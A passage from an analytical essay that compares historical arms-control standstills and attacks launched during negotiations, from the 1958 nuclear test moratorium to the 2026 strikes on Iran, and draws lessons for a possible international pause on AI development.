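On 22 August 1958, Eisenhower offered to suspend nuclear tests from 31 October, when talks were due to open, which gave everyone ten weeks' notice of the freeze. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all held last-minute tests in September and October, and the Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November. Edward Teller, who ran the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, said in late September that the laboratory wanted to test several small weapons before the halt began. This is better evidence of a rush than the Chinese chip orders of 2025, because the countries that rushed were parties to the freeze and Teller tied his tests to its starting date.

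None of the three openly tested again until 1 September 1961, almost 34 months later. No treaty required this. Each government had only stated its intentions, and the American commitment expired on 31 December 1959. Eisenhower declared the country free to resume testing but continued to hold back voluntarily. One speaker in the Senate debate on the later treaty, as recorded in the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, called the moratorium "merely a de facto suspension".

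Inspectors never began work. Soviet negotiators at first wanted a veto over visits to suspicious sites. In July 1960 they offered three visits a year without a veto, but the Americans and British wanted 20.

A mistake made the disagreement worse. American scientists analysed data from underground tests in 1958 and concluded that small earthquakes resembling explosions were much more common in the Soviet Union than the Geneva experts had thought. Eisenhower's science adviser told him that inspectors would have to investigate about 1,715 tremors a year to have any real chance of catching a series of small tests. The Soviets were right to dispute the American figures, but the underlying work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years.

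Each government therefore relied on its own sensors and spies. In April 1961 Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, told President Kennedy that it would be a "matter of luck" whether American intelligence caught a small Soviet test. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted to keep inspectors out because, as he later wrote, they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Coe and Vaynman see this kind of exposure as the main obstacle to arms control.

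The negotiators came closest to a deal in the spring of 1960. They had agreed to ban all but small underground tests. At a summit in Paris, their leaders were to settle the number of inspections and the length of a moratorium on the small tests. On 1 May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and the summit collapsed. The flight was not part of the test talks, but it ruined them. An AI agent that broke into a foreign laboratory during talks on a pause could do similar damage.

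France never joined the moratorium. It exploded its first nuclear weapon in the Sahara on 13 February 1960 and three more by the end of April 1961. Soviet diplomats complained that France was testing on its allies' behalf, which gave Moscow a useful excuse, although four tests by a newcomer could teach the Americans very little. The tests did help France catch up, and a freeze between the leading AI states would give an outsider the same opportunity.

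### How the Soviet Union prepared to break out

At the end of August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would test again. The White House (1961) condemned the decision on 30 August, and the first explosion followed on 1 September.

A week later, American intelligence analysts considered why the Soviet Union had resumed testing, in an estimate since published as the Office of the Historian's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961). They thought Soviet military leaders had wanted new tests for some time, most urgently to develop missile defences. In their view, the crisis over West Berlin had then given Khrushchev a political reason to show strength, and he had probably decided in late July. The analysts did not mention the French tests.

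They also believed that Soviet leaders had spent the spring expecting the United States to resume first and take the blame. This was reasonable, since Kennedy told his National Security Council in early August that "we should clearly resume testing fairly soon", though he worried about the reaction at the United Nations. Both governments wanted to test and would have liked the other to go first.

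The moratorium had also kept the Soviet Union in second place. Eisenhower's scientists had advised in 1958 that a ban would preserve important American advantages. In September 1961 a Soviet diplomat complained that his country had held 70 tests and the United States more than a hundred. The true American figure was closer to 200. China might well prefer a freeze to a race, as Plan A assumes, but the Soviet case shows that a trailing state can also tire of staying behind.

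The moratorium stopped nuclear explosions but none of the preparations for them. At a meeting of senior American officials on 22 November 1961, recorded in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, Herbert Scoville of the CIA said that the Soviets had probably been preparing the logistics for tests since the spring and had begun a heavy build-up in the north in July. Their designers had worked vigorously since 1958.

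Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, was most worried that even a signed treaty would not prevent such preparations. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, asked whether negotiators could add something to the treaty to prevent them, but the officials could think of nothing.

In *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament*, a White House address of 2 March 1962, Kennedy told the public that the Soviets had held more than 40 tests in two months. Before the moratorium, the United States had tested 20 weapons of about a megaton or more and the Soviets 16. The Soviets had now tested 30. Kennedy said that this had not given them superiority, but that another such series might if the West stood still.

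He also accused the Soviets of using the negotiations to stop the West from testing while they prepared in secret. The timing only partly supports him. Any government that thought talks might fail would have done the design work of 1958 to 1960, and the United States was doing the same. Serious preparation for a test series seems to have begun only in 1961, so the Soviets may have negotiated sincerely for two years before they lost interest.

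### How quickly the United States responded

The United States held an underground test on 15 September, two weeks after the first Soviet explosion. It yielded only 2.6 kilotons, although Kennedy had wanted a larger explosion than the first Soviet test, which yielded at least 100. Underground testing was slow. In one case engineers dug for almost two months to reach a usable sample of the debris. Larger weapons had to be tested in the open air, and Kennedy authorised a series of atmospheric tests to begin on 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union had resumed testing.

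This delay was partly political, because Kennedy disliked atmospheric testing and made a last attempt in April to get Khrushchev to agree to inspections. There were also practical reasons. Kennedy said that top scientists would not concentrate on preparing an experiment that might never happen, and that keeping whole laboratories on standby had proved impossible. The speaker in the Senate debate pointed out that the laboratories had hired more staff during the moratorium and had managed a test within two weeks.

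The laboratories were ready for small tests but not large ones. A paused AI developer might likewise restart modest training runs within days but need months to restart its largest if the engineers had moved to other projects. In Gan's example, an eight-month delay in restarting would make an agreement impossible from the start.

For either superpower, acting first during the moratorium meant resuming nuclear tests before the other did. Each could devastate the other, so neither had good reason to start a war over a test. Kennedy's advisers did consider military action against China, which was outside the talks, if a test ban failed to stop its nuclear programme. They discussed perhaps acting jointly with the Soviet Union. In July 1963 Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to sound out Khrushchev, who showed no interest. Two states that reassure each other may therefore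 leave a third in more danger.

### The treaty of 1963

The Soviet return to testing made the next standstill harder to arrange. In *Letter from Seaborg to Rusk, October 7*, Seaborg warned that governments would keep extending any time limit until it suited Moscow to break the standstill. When talks resumed in November 1961, the American negotiator Arthur Dean said there was "no chance whatsoever" of a promise not to test before a treaty, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

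Kennedy allowed one short exception in January 1963, when he postponed underground tests during a round of talks. But he kept the laboratories ready to resume at any time and again refused an indefinite moratorium (Kennedy, 1963, *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*).

By then the Soviets would accept two or three inspections a year and Kennedy had authorised his officials to settle for five, but the two sides still failed to agree. On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground.

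That treaty needed no inspectors, since each country could detect most of the banned tests from a distance. In 1961 American acoustic sensors had detected the first Soviet test that year almost as soon as it happened. The drawback was that testing moved underground, where it became routine. France and China refused to sign, and China exploded its first bomb in October 1964.

### Cuba, October 1962

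On 22 October 1962 Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was building missile sites in Cuba and that the US Navy would stop ships carrying weapons to the island, a measure he called a quarantine. Two days later U Thant, the acting Secretary-General of the United Nations, sent identical messages to Kennedy and Khrushchev. He asked both to refrain from anything that might bring "the risk of war", according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the exchange.

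Thant proposed a voluntary suspension of two or three weeks, during which the Soviet Union would send no more arms to Cuba and the United States would stop searching ships. Zorin, the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations, relayed the proposal to Moscow (Zorin, 1962), and Khrushchev accepted it the next day.

Khrushchev had good reason to accept Thant's proposal, because it would have let Soviet crews keep working on the missile sites. Thant had told the Security Council that a halt to construction would help, but he had not made it part of the exchange. Kennedy would have given up the quarantine without getting anything that slowed work on the missiles. Each day of waiting made it more likely that an air strike would leave some missiles able to fire back.

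In his *Message to the Acting Secretary General of the United Nations* of 25 October, Kennedy politely said that he wanted a peaceful solution, but he did not agree to the suspension. By 27 October he was insisting that work on the sites stop, and that the Soviets make the missiles inoperable under UN supervision, before negotiators discussed anything else. He kept the air strike in reserve, and that same day the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended that he launch it by the morning of 29 October unless there was clear proof that the Soviets were dismantling the weapons. A two-week standstill would have lasted well into November, past the date they recommended for the strike.

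Thant had more success with a narrower request. He asked the United States to help avoid an incident at sea, in a message that Stevenson (1962) passed to Washington in *Telegram 1458 from USUN to Rusk, October 24*. Khrushchev agreed to keep his ships away from the quarantine line for a time, and Kennedy agreed that the navy would avoid a confrontation if the ships stayed away. This left the missiles where they were, but it made a ship's captain less likely to start a war while the leaders were still bargaining.

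Khrushchev announced on 28 October that he would withdraw the missiles. Kennedy replied that afternoon through the Department of State (1962), before the official text had reached him. Fidel Castro refused to admit inspectors, so American aircraft and ships watched the missiles leave. The episode lasted less than a week, so it is limited evidence about a pause lasting years. Still, Kennedy's objection would apply to an AI standstill that halted chip exports but let both sides finish training runs already under way.

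### North Korea, 1994

In May 1994 North Korea began to unload fuel from a small reactor at Yongbyon. The fuel contained enough plutonium for several bombs, and unloading it destroyed evidence of how much plutonium the country had already extracted. A Pentagon brief of 19 May noted press comments attributed to Defense Secretary William Perry calling the unloading a "near-term crisis" (Department of Defense, *03 F 1767 docs concerning Negotiations with Korea*). Once North Korea had separated the plutonium, it could hide the material anywhere, and an attack on Yongbyon would achieve much less.

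US officials considered destroying North Korea's reactor with a cruise missile. The Pentagon estimated that winning a resulting war would involve 52,000 American casualties in the first three months, according to The Week's *Pentagon documents reveal how America once planned for a nuclear war*. One person interviewed by PBS thought the US could contain the risk by warning North Korea beforehand that its regime would fall if it retaliated against the South. Perry said of the American vow to prevent a North Korean bomb that "then we really meant it" (Philstar, 2017).

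Former president Jimmy Carter met the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, in Pyongyang on 16 June. Kim offered to freeze the nuclear programme if the United States resumed high-level talks. He also offered to let the last two inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, stay in the country. On 22 June President Clinton dropped his threat of sanctions and agreed to talk. The Heritage Foundation's *Fixing Jimmy Carter's Mistakes* criticised this decision.

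Monitoring began with the freeze because the inspectors were already in North Korea. The talks opened in Geneva on 8 July, the day Kim died, and resumed in August. They produced a deal on 21 October, as *1994 Agreed Framework* recounts. North Korea would keep its reactor and its plutonium-extraction plant shut and stop building two larger reactors. In return, it would receive fuel oil and two reactors less suited to making bombs.

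The freeze covered known sites. According to Atomic Archive's text of the *Agreed Framework*, routine inspections of other facilities would resume only once there was a contract to supply the new reactors. This made the deal easier to sign but limited what inspectors could see.

Perry reviewed American policy in 1999 and concluded in NCNK's *Perry Report* that the deal had verifiably stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon, and that without it North Korea could have made enough plutonium for a significant number of weapons. But he had serious concerns about possible work elsewhere. A visit to a suspected underground site at Kumchang-ni had settled only some of them.

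In October 2002, American officials accused North Korea of secretly developing uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. The United States and its partners responded by stopping the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

The Daily Beast argued that the deal had let North Korea hide its weapons programme until it could build a working bomb. North Korea did work on uranium in secret, but its 2006 bomb used plutonium, and most of the plutonium it had by then came from fuel that was under seal until the freeze collapsed. The freeze held off both the bomb and the air strike for eight and a half years. It failed because it covered plutonium but left uranium nearly unmonitored.

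### Syria, 2013

On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. President Obama threatened to strike the Syrian government, then asked Congress for approval. On 14 September the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria joined the treaty that bans them. The United States held off on the strike, Israel National News reported.

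International inspectors started work in Syria on 6 October, according to a timeline in The Express Tribune. By the end of the month, Syria had destroyed all its declared production equipment, and more than 1,000 tonnes of chemicals and weapons were under tamper-proof seal. Less than seven weeks after the agreement, and well before any of the declared stock left the country, Syria could no longer use it without breaking a seal. By 7 November, the inspectors had verified all but one of the 23 declared sites.

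Removing the chemicals took longer. The first shipment sailed in January 2014, and the timetable slipped because of the civil war and delays by the Syrian government, according to Naharnet's *Syria's Declared Chemical Arms '100% Destroyed'*. The last 8 percent of the 1,300 tons left that June, CBS News reported in *All of Syria's declared chemical weapons removed, official says*. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which ran the inspections with the UN, verified the destruction of 13 facilities for making, mixing and loading the weapons. OPCW (2025) confirmed that all the declared chemicals shipped out in 2014 had been destroyed.

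Syria's chemical weapons declaration was false or incomplete. In February 2026, after more than 11 years of checking, the OPCW reported that it still could not regard the declaration as accurate and complete (OPCW, 2026). Syrian forces used sarin again in April 2017, and three days later American missiles hit the airbase that Syria had used to launch the attack. The deal had held off an American strike for about three and a half years.

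Obama might not have struck Syria in 2013 even without the deal to remove its chemical weapons. Britain's parliament had voted against joining an attack, and Congress looked unlikely to approve one. The United States also lost little by waiting, because Syria's arsenal was not growing and American forces could hit it just as easily later.

The case supports one claim made for deterrence, that fear of attack can persuade a government to accept inspections quickly. But China, unlike Syria, could retaliate against the United States on a comparable scale, and it might respond to a similar threat by preparing for war.

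### Iran, 2013 to 2015

By 2013 Iran was enriching uranium to nearly 20 percent, which takes most of the work needed to reach the roughly 90 percent used in weapons. Israel had threatened for years to bomb Iran's enrichment plants. On 24 November 2013 Iran reached an interim deal, the Joint Plan of Action, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It took effect on 20 January 2014 and was meant to last six months.

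Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 percent and agreed to dilute or convert its roughly 200 kilograms of uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent. The deal let Iran keep running the centrifuges it was already using but barred it from installing more or finishing a reactor at Arak that might have produced plutonium. IAEA inspectors already worked in Iran, and the deal gave them daily access to its two enrichment plants.

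In return, Iran received sanctions relief that American officials valued at about $7 billion, including $4.2 billion of its own frozen money, released in instalments. The instalments worked much like the refundable deposit that Patell and Guest describe, because Iran would have lost the remaining payments if inspectors had caught it cheating.

The parties missed their July 2014 deadline and extended the deal. They extended it again in November, and several times by a few days in the summer of 2015, before reaching a full agreement on 14 July. The interim limits, originally set for six months, stayed in force for almost two years, until that agreement took effect on 16 January 2016.

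Seaborg had feared that repeated extensions would help whichever side was preparing to cheat. In Iran, the extensions did little harm because the inspections continued and the uranium closest to weapons grade was gone. Each extension left Israel and the United States about as able to respond as before.

Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, called the interim deal a "historic mistake" and lobbied the US Congress against a final one. But Israel did not attack Iran while the interim deal was in force. Inspectors were at the plants every day, so Israel could expect to learn of any rush to build a bomb in time to respond, which made waiting less risky. An attack would also have wrecked talks that Israel's most important ally was leading.

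The interim deal was probably only part of the reason Israel did not attack Iran while it was in force. Israel had also held back in the years before the deal, when Iran's stockpile was growing. Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow lay so deep inside a mountain that Israel could probably not have destroyed it without American help. The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 came long after the interim deal had ended.

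### Stopping the clock and starting inspections

| Standstill | How long it lasted | Did it stop what made waiting costly? | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | 34 months | No, preparations continued | Never |
| Cuba (Thant's proposal) | Never took effect | No, work on the sites could continue | None proposed |
| North Korea | 8½ years | Yes for plutonium, no for uranium | Already there |
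| Syria | About 3½ years until an American strike | Yes for the declared stock | Within weeks |
| Iran | 2 years | Yes, and partly reversed it | Already there |

No government that joined one of these standstills attacked another over the frozen activity while the freeze held. That is encouraging, but there are only five cases, and governments that accept a standstill are probably more willing to wait than those that refuse one. Several would-be attackers also had other strong reasons to hold back, such as the danger to South Korea.

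The standstills did much less to prevent secret work. During them, the Soviet Union prepared nuclear tests, North Korea worked on uranium and Syria kept back part of its chemical weapons programme. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so the test moratorium is probably the closest guide to how an AI standstill between them would fail. The moratorium ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing, after months in which Washington and Moscow each expected the other to do so.

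Halting the other side's progress seems to have mattered most to governments that were considering an attack. Under the earlier test for waiting, a standstill helps by preserving the value of acting later, as the Iranian deal did for Israel. Thant's proposal would have reduced that value for Kennedy, because it would have lifted the quarantine and left the missiles in place.

The evidence on inspections is more mixed. The uninspected test moratorium outlasted the closely inspected deal with Iran, though the Iranian deal ended because a better one replaced it. Inspectors in North Korea and Syria did well at known sites but much less well at finding the rest. Even partial inspection helped keep the peace, because the United States could see that the most urgent danger was under control. During the test moratorium, by contrast, American officials could not tell whether the Soviets were already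 cheating.

### How AI differs

Inspectors in these cases had physical things to check. They could count fuel rods, seal tanks of chemicals and measure how far Iran had enriched its uranium. The nearest equivalent in AI is the chip, which inspectors could count and seal as they did Syria's stockpile. But Syria lost no income when it gave up sarin, whereas owners of AI chips earn money from them every day by serving customers and would resist having them switched off.

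AI models are harder to control than uranium. A government can copy a model's weights onto a few drives and hide them, so inspectors who watched it delete one copy could never be sure there was no other. The Iranian deal reversed some of the country's nuclear progress by diluting uranium. An AI standstill could stop developers from training better models, but it could hardly take away the capabilities they already had.

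A breakout from an AI standstill would also be harder to notice. Sensors can detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from thousands of miles away, and American aircraft could photograph the missile sites in Cuba. A data centre training a banned model looks much the same from above as one running models for customers. The United States knew within hours that the test moratorium had ended, but a government might not know for months that an AI standstill had ended in secret.

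Research would probably continue more easily during an AI pause than it did during the test moratorium. Seaborg told Kennedy that by late 1961 American scientists had learned about as much as they could from their 1958 test data without new experiments. Weapons designers could not be sure that an advanced design worked until they exploded it. During an AI pause, researchers could keep testing ideas in training runs below a cap, with help from existing models. A government that broke the pause after three years might therefore gain more than the Soviet Union did by resuming tests.

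How much a breakout from an AI pause would matter depends on how AI develops. After the Soviet tests, each superpower could still destroy the other, and the United States had time to run its own tests. If AI improves gradually, as Mazarr expects, a rival could probably recover from a breakout in the same way. If a few months' lead can become a decisive advantage, a response as slow as the American one in 1961 and 1962 would come too late.

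The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty was a compromise that banned the nuclear tests countries could detect from a distance and left underground tests legal. An AI agreement could likewise limit only the largest training runs, which are the hardest to hide. It would be quicker to negotiate than a full pause and would need fewer inspectors, but developers would put more effort into whatever remained legal, as the nuclear powers did with underground testing.

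## Attacks launched while talks were open

No government that joined those standstills attacked another over the frozen activity, but governments have attacked during diplomacy that had not yet produced a freeze. Japan did so in 1941 and Israel in 1967. Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007 while the American president was arguing for diplomacy. In June 2025 it attacked Iran, two days before a planned round of US–Iranian talks. In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran together, two days after the mediator reported significant progress.

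### Japan, 1941

Japan had been at war in China since 1937. When its troops moved into southern French Indochina in July 1941, President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States. *How Roosevelt Attacked Japan at Pearl Harbor* (Butow, 1996), an article that rejects the claim in its title, reports that officials below Roosevelt turned the freeze into a full trade embargo, which stopped shipments of oil. Japan had bought most of its oil from the United States, so with each month of talks it used up more of the reserves it would need in a war.

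The two governments had held informal talks in Washington since the spring. They disagreed about trade, Japan's alliance with Germany and Italy, and above all the withdrawal of Japanese troops from China.

Japan's leaders negotiated against a series of deadlines. According to *The 6th Imperial Conference*, a commentary by the Japanese government archive JACAR, they agreed on 6 September to continue the talks while preparing for war by the end of October, and to fight if Washington had not met their demands by early October. The early October deadline passed without a deal or a war. Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoe fell from power on 16 October, and General Hideki Tojo replaced him.

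Tojo's government reviewed its options in the last week of October, and *APPENDIX No 2* to a post-war study gives the conclusions in translation. On diplomatic grounds, the review favoured starting a war in about March 1942, when Britain and the Soviet Union would be weaker in Asia. But its military assessment was that waiting until March would make an offensive "absolutely impossible". Allied air strength in the Philippines, Malaya and the Dutch East Indies had grown by a little over 10 percent in two months, about 4,000 more soldiers were arriving in the Philippines and Malaya each month, and 11 new air bases would be ready early in the new year. The review therefore set early December as the latest date for war.

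Japan also saw no hope of a quick diplomatic success, and suspected that Washington was dragging out the talks until its forces were ready. That was partly true. The congressional committee that investigated Pearl Harbor wrote in its *Review of the diplomatic conversations between the United States and Japan* that Washington wanted to turn Japan away from aggression but also to give its own army and navy more time. Secretary of State Cordell Hull testified that he had always put the odds of a peaceful settlement below one in 20. Under the earlier test for waiting, those odds were good enough for the United States, which grew stronger with every month of delay, but far too low for Japan, which grew weaker.

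On 5 November Japan's leaders approved two final proposals, described in JACAR's *The 7th Imperial Conference*. Draft A would have kept Japanese troops in parts of China for about 25 years. Under Draft B, a more limited fallback, Japan would leave southern Indochina and the United States would sell it oil again. The same day, naval headquarters ordered the fleet to prepare for war. Tokyo told its diplomats to reach an agreement by 25 November and later gave them until the 29th. American codebreakers read the message extending the deadline, which said that things were "automatically going to" happen after that.

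U.S. officials considered answering with a truce. The State Department's *Draft of Proposed “Modus Vivendi” With Japan*, dated 22 November, proposed a three-month truce that could be extended if both sides agreed. Japan would have withdrawn from southern Indochina and kept no more than 25,000 troops in the north. Each side would have unfrozen the other's assets and promised not to advance by force in the Pacific. Officials wrote the last version on 25 November, then dropped the proposal without showing it to the Japanese.

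China, which was outside the talks, had fought hard against the proposed deal. R. G. Casey, Australia's representative in Washington, reported that the other governments consulted wanted to "buy time but as cheaply as possible", but that China's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, had protested to Roosevelt in the strongest terms. Casey (1941) explained in *Cablegram 1037* that the Chinese thought their people would see any such deal as a betrayal. Two days later, a State Department official said that China was not chiefly to blame and that all the governments consulted had contributed to the decision. Washington had also learned that a large Japanese force was sailing south from Shanghai.

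On 26 November Hull instead gave the Japanese a broad outline of a permanent settlement, which called for their troops to leave China and Indochina. When one envoy asked whether this was the reply to Japan's truce proposal, Hull cited public turmoil in both countries, according to the American *Memorandum Regarding a Conversation Between the Secretary Of State, the Japanese Ambassador* (1941).

The Japanese carriers had already left for Hawaii on the morning of 26 November, Japanese time, with orders to turn back if the talks produced an agreement. JACAR's *The Hawaii Strategic Task Force engages in a sortie from Hitokappu Bay* reports that on 2 December the head of the naval staff repeated that the fleet should withdraw if the two countries reached an agreement before 8 December, the date set for war (7 December in Hawaii). An imperial conference had decided on war on 1 December, on the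 ground that the negotiations had failed, but Japan's envoys kept meeting American officials.

The truce might not have stopped the attack even if Hull had offered it. Three months from late November would have taken Japan to the end of February, close to when its own planners thought an offensive would become impossible. In return, Japan would have received its money but only limited trade, because the draft left American export controls in place. The last version allowed some oil for civilian use. Like U Thant's proposal to Kennedy over Cuba, the draft would have paused the diplomatic dispute while the military balance kept shifting, this time in Washington's favour. But Tokyo had itself asked for a short-term deal and kept a means of recalling the fleet, so it might have accepted a truce that provided enough oil.

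Historians still argue about Roosevelt's intentions. In *The China Card*, Pash contrasts Charles Beard, who accused Roosevelt of secretly manoeuvring Japan into war, with more balanced writers such as Herbert Feis, who blamed rigid American diplomacy and infighting. Butow replies that Hull's note was not an ultimatum, because it set no deadline and left the timing of the withdrawal open, and that it did not cause the decision for war, because it reached Tokyo after the fleet had sailed. *Democracy, Deception, and Entry into War* (McAllister, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2013) is an online exchange that debates the oil embargo. In it, Marc Trachtenberg says Roosevelt may have used the crisis in Asia as a way into the war in Europe, but dismisses as baseless the charge that Roosevelt arranged for Japan to attack Pearl Harbor. Dan Reiter thinks the embargo was meant to deter Japan, in which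 case it instead gave Japan a reason to start a war by a fixed date.

### Israel and Egypt, 1967

In May 1967 Egypt moved its army into the Sinai, expelled the UN peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. President Lyndon Johnson asked Israel not to act alone while he tried to assemble an international naval force to reopen the straits. Israel's cabinet agreed on 23 May to wait 48 hours. On 28 May, after splitting evenly over whether to go to war, it agreed to give Johnson about two more weeks.

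Waiting hurt Israel. It had called up most of its reservists, and the economy could not run for long without them. Its war plan depended on destroying Egypt's air force on the ground, which required surprise. On 30 May Jordan signed a defence pact with Egypt, which added another front. Few countries offered ships for Johnson's naval force.

Israel stopped waiting when its leaders concluded that the Americans would neither open the straits soon nor punish Israel for attacking. Meir Amit, the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service, returned from Washington with that impression in the first days of June. The cabinet voted for war on 4 June, and Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force the next morning. Zakaria Mohieddin, Egypt's vice-president, had been due in Washington on 7 June to discuss the crisis.

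Johnson's secretary of state, Dean Rusk, later wrote that Mohieddin's visit had offered a real chance of reopening the straits. Israelis had reason to fear even a successful visit, because a compromise might have left part of the blockade in place and the Egyptian army on their border. A promising meeting can therefore hasten an attack by a party that is outside the meeting and expects to dislike the result.

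The main dispute is whether Egypt was about to attack. Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's chief of staff in 1967, said the following year that he did not believe Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had wanted war. In 1982 Menachem Begin, who had joined the cabinet during the crisis, said Israel had decided to attack. But Egyptian commanders had prepared an offensive for late May, which Nasser cancelled, and Israel could not be sure he would cancel the next one. Scholars also disagree about how far Johnson had consented to Israel's attack. William Quandt, a former White House official who studied the records, compared the American signal to a yellow traffic light.

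The case fits Fearon's condition for a first-strike advantage unusually well. Each air force was far more likely to win if it struck while the other's planes were parked on their runways. Sabotaging an AI programme gives that kind of advantage only if it also prevents the victim from hitting back.

### Syria, 2007

In the spring of 2007 Israel showed American officials photographs from inside a building at al-Kibar, in the Syrian desert. The photographs appeared to show a reactor much like the one at Yongbyon in North Korea. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb the building.

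Bush declined in July. The CIA was confident that the building was a reactor but had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because analysts had not found a plant for extracting plutonium. According to his memoir, *Decision Points*, Bush preferred to expose the reactor publicly and demand that Syria dismantle it under inspection, with force in reserve. Olmert told him this was unacceptable. Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on the night of 5–6 September.

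No one had offered Syria negotiations over the reactor when Israel bombed it. Israel had two main objections to waiting for diplomacy. Bombing a working reactor could have spread radioactive material near the Euphrates, so a strike without that risk was possible only before Syria started it up. Public diplomacy would also have warned Syria, which could have added air defences or placed civilians at the site. Exposing a secret data centre during talks on a pause would create a similar problem, because the owner could start copying its models elsewhere as soon as it knew inspectors were coming.

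Syria has denied that the building was a reactor. It cleared the site before letting in inspectors from the IAEA, which concluded in 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor. It is unclear whether Bush's plan would have worked. Syria kept its project secret for years and later obstructed inspectors, which counts against the plan. But it could not have stopped American bombers, and it gave up most of its chemical weapons in 2013 when it faced a similar threat.

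### Iran, June 2025

In March 2025 President Trump wrote to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, proposing talks on the country's nuclear programme and setting a limit of about two months. American and Iranian envoys first met in Oman on 12 April. By late May they had held five rounds of talks, and Trump said the two sides were close to an agreement with strong inspections. An adviser to Khamenei said the control Trump wanted was a fantasy. The sides had not settled whether Iran could continue enriching uranium.

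Israel, which was not part of the talks between the United States and Iran, attacked Iran on 13 June, killing senior commanders and nuclear scientists and bombing nuclear sites. Iran then called off the sixth round of talks, due in Oman on 15 June. On 22 June the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites.

Israeli leaders gave two reasons for not waiting. The first was that the danger was growing. The IAEA had reported on 31 May that Iran held a record amount of uranium enriched to nearly weapons grade, and on 12 June the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. The second was that the opportunity might pass, since earlier fighting had weakened Iran's air defences and its Lebanese ally, Hezbollah. Prime Minister Netanyahu said afterwards that he had ordered preparations in November 2024 and had first intended to attack in April. If so, Israel had largely made its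 plan before the talks began, and the lack of progress in them could at most explain when it attacked.

On the day of the attack, Trump said that his 60-day limit had run out and that it was day 61. It was 62 days since the first meeting, and a limit counted from his letter would have expired in May. Nobody had published a start date, so Iran could reasonably take the meeting planned for 15 June as a sign that it still had time. A deadline puts pressure on negotiators only if they know when it falls. This one also gave Israel a date after which an attack would look like enforcement of Trump's limit.

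Officials dispute how urgent the threat was and how much Washington was involved. American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a weapon, but Netanyahu said it could do so within a very short time. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the attack unilateral. The day before the attack, Trump had said that an Israeli strike might ruin the chance of a deal. Israeli officials later told reporters that public signs of disagreement had been part of a joint deception. Those officials had reason to present the two governments as close allies, and Trump had reason to seem well informed, so neither account is fully reliable.

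### Iran, February 2026

Talks resumed in Oman on 6 February 2026, after Iran violently suppressed mass protests. Before the second round, in Geneva on 17 February, Trump said he thought the Iranians wanted a deal (WSKG, *U.S. and Iran to hold a second round of nuclear talks*, 2026). Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said he had brought "real ideas" but ruled out "submission before threats".

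Afterwards Iran announced agreement on guiding principles, and the two sides were to exchange draft texts. Hilotin (2026), in *Tehran’s ‘3 red lines’*, cites a Guardian report, based on Iranian sources, that the American envoys had accepted enrichment below 5 percent. Iran offered to dilute its most highly enriched uranium but refused to discuss its missiles, which Rubio called a "big problem".

The third round took place in Geneva on 26 February. Oman's foreign minister, the mediator, spoke of "significant progress" and said technical talks would follow in Vienna the next week. But just before the round ended, Iranian state television reported that Iran would continue enriching uranium and would not send its stock abroad. KIOS's *U.S.-Iran nuclear talks wrap up with no announcement of a deal* (2026) reports that Trump wanted Iran to stop enrichment completely. The United States and Israel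 attacked Iran on 28 February. The war killed Khamenei and Ali Larijani, who had joined the Iranian side of the negotiations. Iranian drones hit data centres in the Gulf on the second day of the war.

Washington had several reasons to think waiting would weaken its position. KIOS says that Trump saw an opportunity while Iran's government was struggling with dissent at home. He also claimed that Iran was working on missiles that would soon be able to reach the United States. The United States had moved more forces into the region than at any time since 2003, including a second aircraft carrier, and it could not keep them at that readiness indefinitely.

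According to one account, the talks were a cover. The attackers struck between two scheduled meetings, as Israel had done eight months earlier, and their forces had gathered throughout the negotiations. Oman, which had heard both sides, called the bombing "immoral and illegal".

On the other account, the United States negotiated sincerely and attacked because Iran would not accept its terms. Trump had openly threatened to use force if there was no deal, so the build-up was not hidden. If the report about 5 percent enrichment is true, his envoys had offered a real concession. Ali Vaez, an Iran expert at the conflict research organisation International Crisis Group, thought on 26 February that the Americans' return to the talks after a break showed there was enough common ground to continue.

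The build-up and the meetings are consistent with both accounts, because a government that wants a deal under threat and one that has already chosen war would both send ships and envoys. The envoys may also have been sincere while the president was not, or he may have changed his mind after the third round. The date of the order to attack would be much better evidence. Historians know about the recall order to the Japanese fleet because investigators obtained Japan's records after its defeat. Comparable American and Israeli records could remain secret for decades.

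### What a state outside the talks can do

| Attack | Diplomacy at the time | Was the attacker taking part? | Next meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan on the United States, 1941 | Talks in Washington | Yes | None that could have settled the dispute |
| Israel on Egypt, 1967 | American contacts with Egypt | No | In 2 days |
| Israel on Syria, 2007 | An American proposal | No | None |
| Israel on Iran, 2025 | US–Iranian talks | No | In 2 days |
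| United States and Israel on Iran, 2026 | US–Iranian talks | United States yes, Israel no | The following week |

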